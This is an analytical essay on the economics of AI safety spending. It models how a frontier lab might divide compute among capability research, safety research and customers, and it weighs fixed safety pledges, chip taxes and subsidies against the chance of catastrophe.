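Companies' statements about their own choices are better evidence of competition than spending totals are. Anthropic writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its figures to shift if developers coordinated on pacing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the company will not slow down alone and expects to lose to rivals if it does not automate its own research. But a company has an interest in blaming its rivals for what it would have done anyway. A better test would be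 whether the share spent on safety rose after a rule bound every developer.

### Taking compute from customers or from research

If a regulator wanted more safety research, labs would need to find computing power for it. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* models a single regulated lab without competition. It uses the takeoff model from Gan's work on competing labs, except that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, because the lab learns from studying the systems it already runs. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute devoted to safety, so doubling that share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

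At full speed, the lab gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. A regulator can move compute into safety from either of the other two uses.

Taking compute for safety from customers does not change the development schedule, but customers get less service. The value of that service rises with the square root of their compute, so losing a fifth of their compute reduces the service's value by about a tenth.

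Taking compute for safety from capability research slows development. The extra time for learning outweighs the longer exposure to existing systems, so a percentage point taken from research lowers cumulative hazard by 25 percent more than a point taken from customers. But the slowdown also hurts customers, who wait longer for better models and for the compute that research no longer needs after the takeoff.

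How much that last delay costs depends on whether the lab can use its research chips to serve customers. The table shows the effect of moving one more percentage point of compute into safety, starting from a safety share of 14.8 percent:

| Source of the compute | Fall in cumulative hazard | Customer services lost | Fall in hazard per 1% of services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 1.3% | 0.026 |
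| Research, if customers can later use the freed chips | 0.041 | 2.1% | 0.019 |
| Research, if they cannot | 0.041 | 1.2% | 0.035 |

The losses are percentages of everything customers would receive during the takeoff. Taking resources for safety from customers causes a smaller loss than taking them from research, but only if customers can use the freed chips. The ranking switches when finishing the takeoff would raise the value of customer services by 34 percent, which happens if customers end up with 63.5 percent of all compute.

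Gan also finds that the answer depends on research's initial share of compute. If research has 65 percent, losing one point barely slows it. Above 64 percent, research is the better source whatever happens to the freed chips. Anthropic's share is 73 percent, so Gan concludes that its extra safety compute should come from research. This conclusion is plausible but not secure, because the 73 percent includes compute used to serve free users. Anthropic's figure for 2025 was at least 62 percent, and an estimate for OpenAI in the same year was about half.

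The best source of extra compute for safety also depends on how quickly additional compute becomes less useful to customers. If its usefulness falls quickly, taking a lot of compute from customers loses much value, and giving them more after the takeoff adds little, so it is better to take the compute from research. If its usefulness barely declines, it is better to take it from customers. Nobody has good long-run evidence on which case is closer to the truth.

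### From 75 percent to 51 percent

In the main scenario, the regulator lets customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff, about two months' worth. All the extra safety compute comes from customers, so development takes 18 months as before. The reduction in risk depends on when the lab uses it:

| Safety share of compute | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
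| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| 25.8% at first, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Over a third at first, falling in steps to 5% | 51.0% |

If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead, the last plan lowers it to 14 percent. Letting the regulator also cut capability research would improve either result by less than one percentage point. Research cuts help more when customers can give up more services. If customers lost 69 percent of their services and the freed chips could be used, the risk would be 21 percent with research cuts and 30 percent without them.

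The lab spends early on safety because each discovery lowers the hazard in every later month, so one made in the last month protects almost nothing. Customers also lose little when early compute goes to safety, since the models it would otherwise run are still weak.

The "early" period lasts most of the time, though. Gan's equations imply that the safety share reaches its minimum of 5 percent after about 15 months, halfway up the capability scale. By then total compute has grown almost sixfold, so 5 percent of it is still more than a quarter of what the lab had at the start. At full speed, three quarters of the danger falls in the remaining three months, when the lab uses the smallest share of its compute for safety. Like the slow path under Gan's common rule, this allocation makes sense only if lessons from weaker models carry over to stronger ones.

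The 51 percent figure also rests on assuming that the danger ends with the takeoff. In a version of the model where the danger continues afterward, the best fixed division of compute with the same service budget leaves a 99 percent chance of catastrophe.

### Why growth models spend later

In the models of Jones and of Trammell and Aschenbrenner, a planner can shift resources toward safety as people get richer. In Gan's model, a regulator instead moves compute from safety to customers as the economy's most advanced technology improves.

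The growth models get their result from the wealth effect. Gan's regulator instead values a unit of customer services equally at every date, however plentiful services become. If customers valued extra services less as they received more, there would be a reason to spend later.

The models also differ in how long the danger lasts. In the growth models it can continue for centuries, so knowledge gained in 2100 can still be used to reduce it for a long time. In Gan's model all the danger falls within the takeoff, and less of it remains each month.

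The last difference is that, in Gan's model, 5 percent of compute produces the same amount of safety knowledge per month whether the lab has a thousand chips or a million, while the same share provides more to customers as the number of chips grows. Producing the same safety knowledge later therefore means giving up more that customers could have had. If safety research also benefited from more chips, part of the reason for devoting compute to it early would disappear.

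The two results can both be right because one covers generations and the other covers 18 months. A society could spend more on safety as it grew richer and still do most of its research before a particular dangerous technology arrived.

### Fixed shares of compute

The best-known promise of this kind came from OpenAI. In July 2023, it pledged to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to research on controlling AI much smarter than people, over the next four years. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received the promised 20 percent.

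OpenAI could have kept this promise and still spent little on safety. The pledge was fixed at a fifth of the compute it had secured by 2023. If its total compute then doubled every year, the pledged amount would be only about 1 percent of the total after four years.

A constant 20 percent of current compute would be a much stronger commitment. If the extra compute came from customers, it would lower the risk from 75 to about 51 percent, according to a direct calculation with Gan's equations. That matches the risk under the best early-spending plan, but customers would lose 18 percent of their services instead of 11.5 percent.

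Writing in the journal *Science* in 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. If Anthropic had applied this share to its research compute in the first half of 2026, it would have spent up to $1.9 billion on safety instead of about $340 million.

In Gan's baseline, research and safety together use 55 percent of compute, so a third of that is about 18 percent. By a similar calculation, taking all the extra safety compute from capability research would lower the chance of catastrophe to about 47 percent. It would also lengthen the takeoff by less than two months. But if customers could have used the freed chips, they would lose services worth about six months of the takeoff.

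A lab could meet the one-third rule without slowing its capability research by taking compute from its customers. It could keep 50 percent of its compute in capability research, raise safety to 25 percent and leave customers the remaining 25 percent. Lost revenue would discourage this, but a lab that cared mainly about winning the race might accept the loss.

Gan finds that a regulator can choose fixed shares without knowing exactly how productive safety research is. If safety work does not also make AI more capable, the fixed shares tested leave the risk within 0.15 percentage points of what the regulator could achieve with full information, in the cases tested with the main budget. If safety work might make AI more capable, the difference can reach 5.9 points. Learning whether safety work speeds up development would remove this loss, but learning whether safety research is weak would not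 reduce it. Telling the two kinds of research apart therefore matters for policy as well as accounting.

IFP, a think tank, proposes that governments encourage companies to move resources out of automated AI research only if that research crosses a threshold of severe risk. Companies could then use the resources to serve customers and develop new applications, or to make the research safer. In Gan's model, both uses would slow development, but only making the research safer would also speed up safety learning.

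### Taxing chips and subsidizing safety

Jones ends his spending paper by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models, should pay for safety research. Such a tax could raise a useful amount, but far less than 1 percent of GDP. In 2025, OpenAI's total costs and Anthropic's compute costs together came to about $41 billion. A 10 percent tax on all of that would have raised about $4 billion, more than twice the grants expected in 2026. Raising 1 percent of GDP, or $310 billion, would take a rate of about 750 percent, even if the companies bought just as much as before.

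The tax would also make every use of compute more expensive, including safety research. A government could exempt safety research, but companies would then have a reason to label more of their work as safety research.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), by Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager, examines whether expensive compute makes AI safer. In their model, competing developers buy compute and divide it between performance, which helps them win, and safety, which lowers the chance of disaster. The developers respond to one another's choices, and the researchers calculate the equilibrium numerically.

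When developers are identical, a chip tax that raises the price of compute makes the race safer only if performance rises faster with spending than safety does, because developers who can afford less compute then lose more performance than safety. If safety benefits more from scale, the tax makes disaster more likely. Nobody has measured which case applies to frontier AI, so the effect of a chip tax on risk is uncertain even before considering how the government spends the revenue.

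Subsidies can also increase the risk of disaster. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make the chance of disaster as low as the government likes. But helping a developer that is only slightly more careful than its rivals often makes the race more dangerous, while helping one that is much more careful usually makes it safer. So a government would need to know how careful each company is, which is hard to judge from the outside.

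Using the revenue to subsidize compute for all developers would reverse the effect of the tax. Paying for safety research directly would avoid that problem, but in Gan's model of competing labs, developers respond to better safety by going faster. To get the full benefit of its spending, a government would also have to limit capability research.
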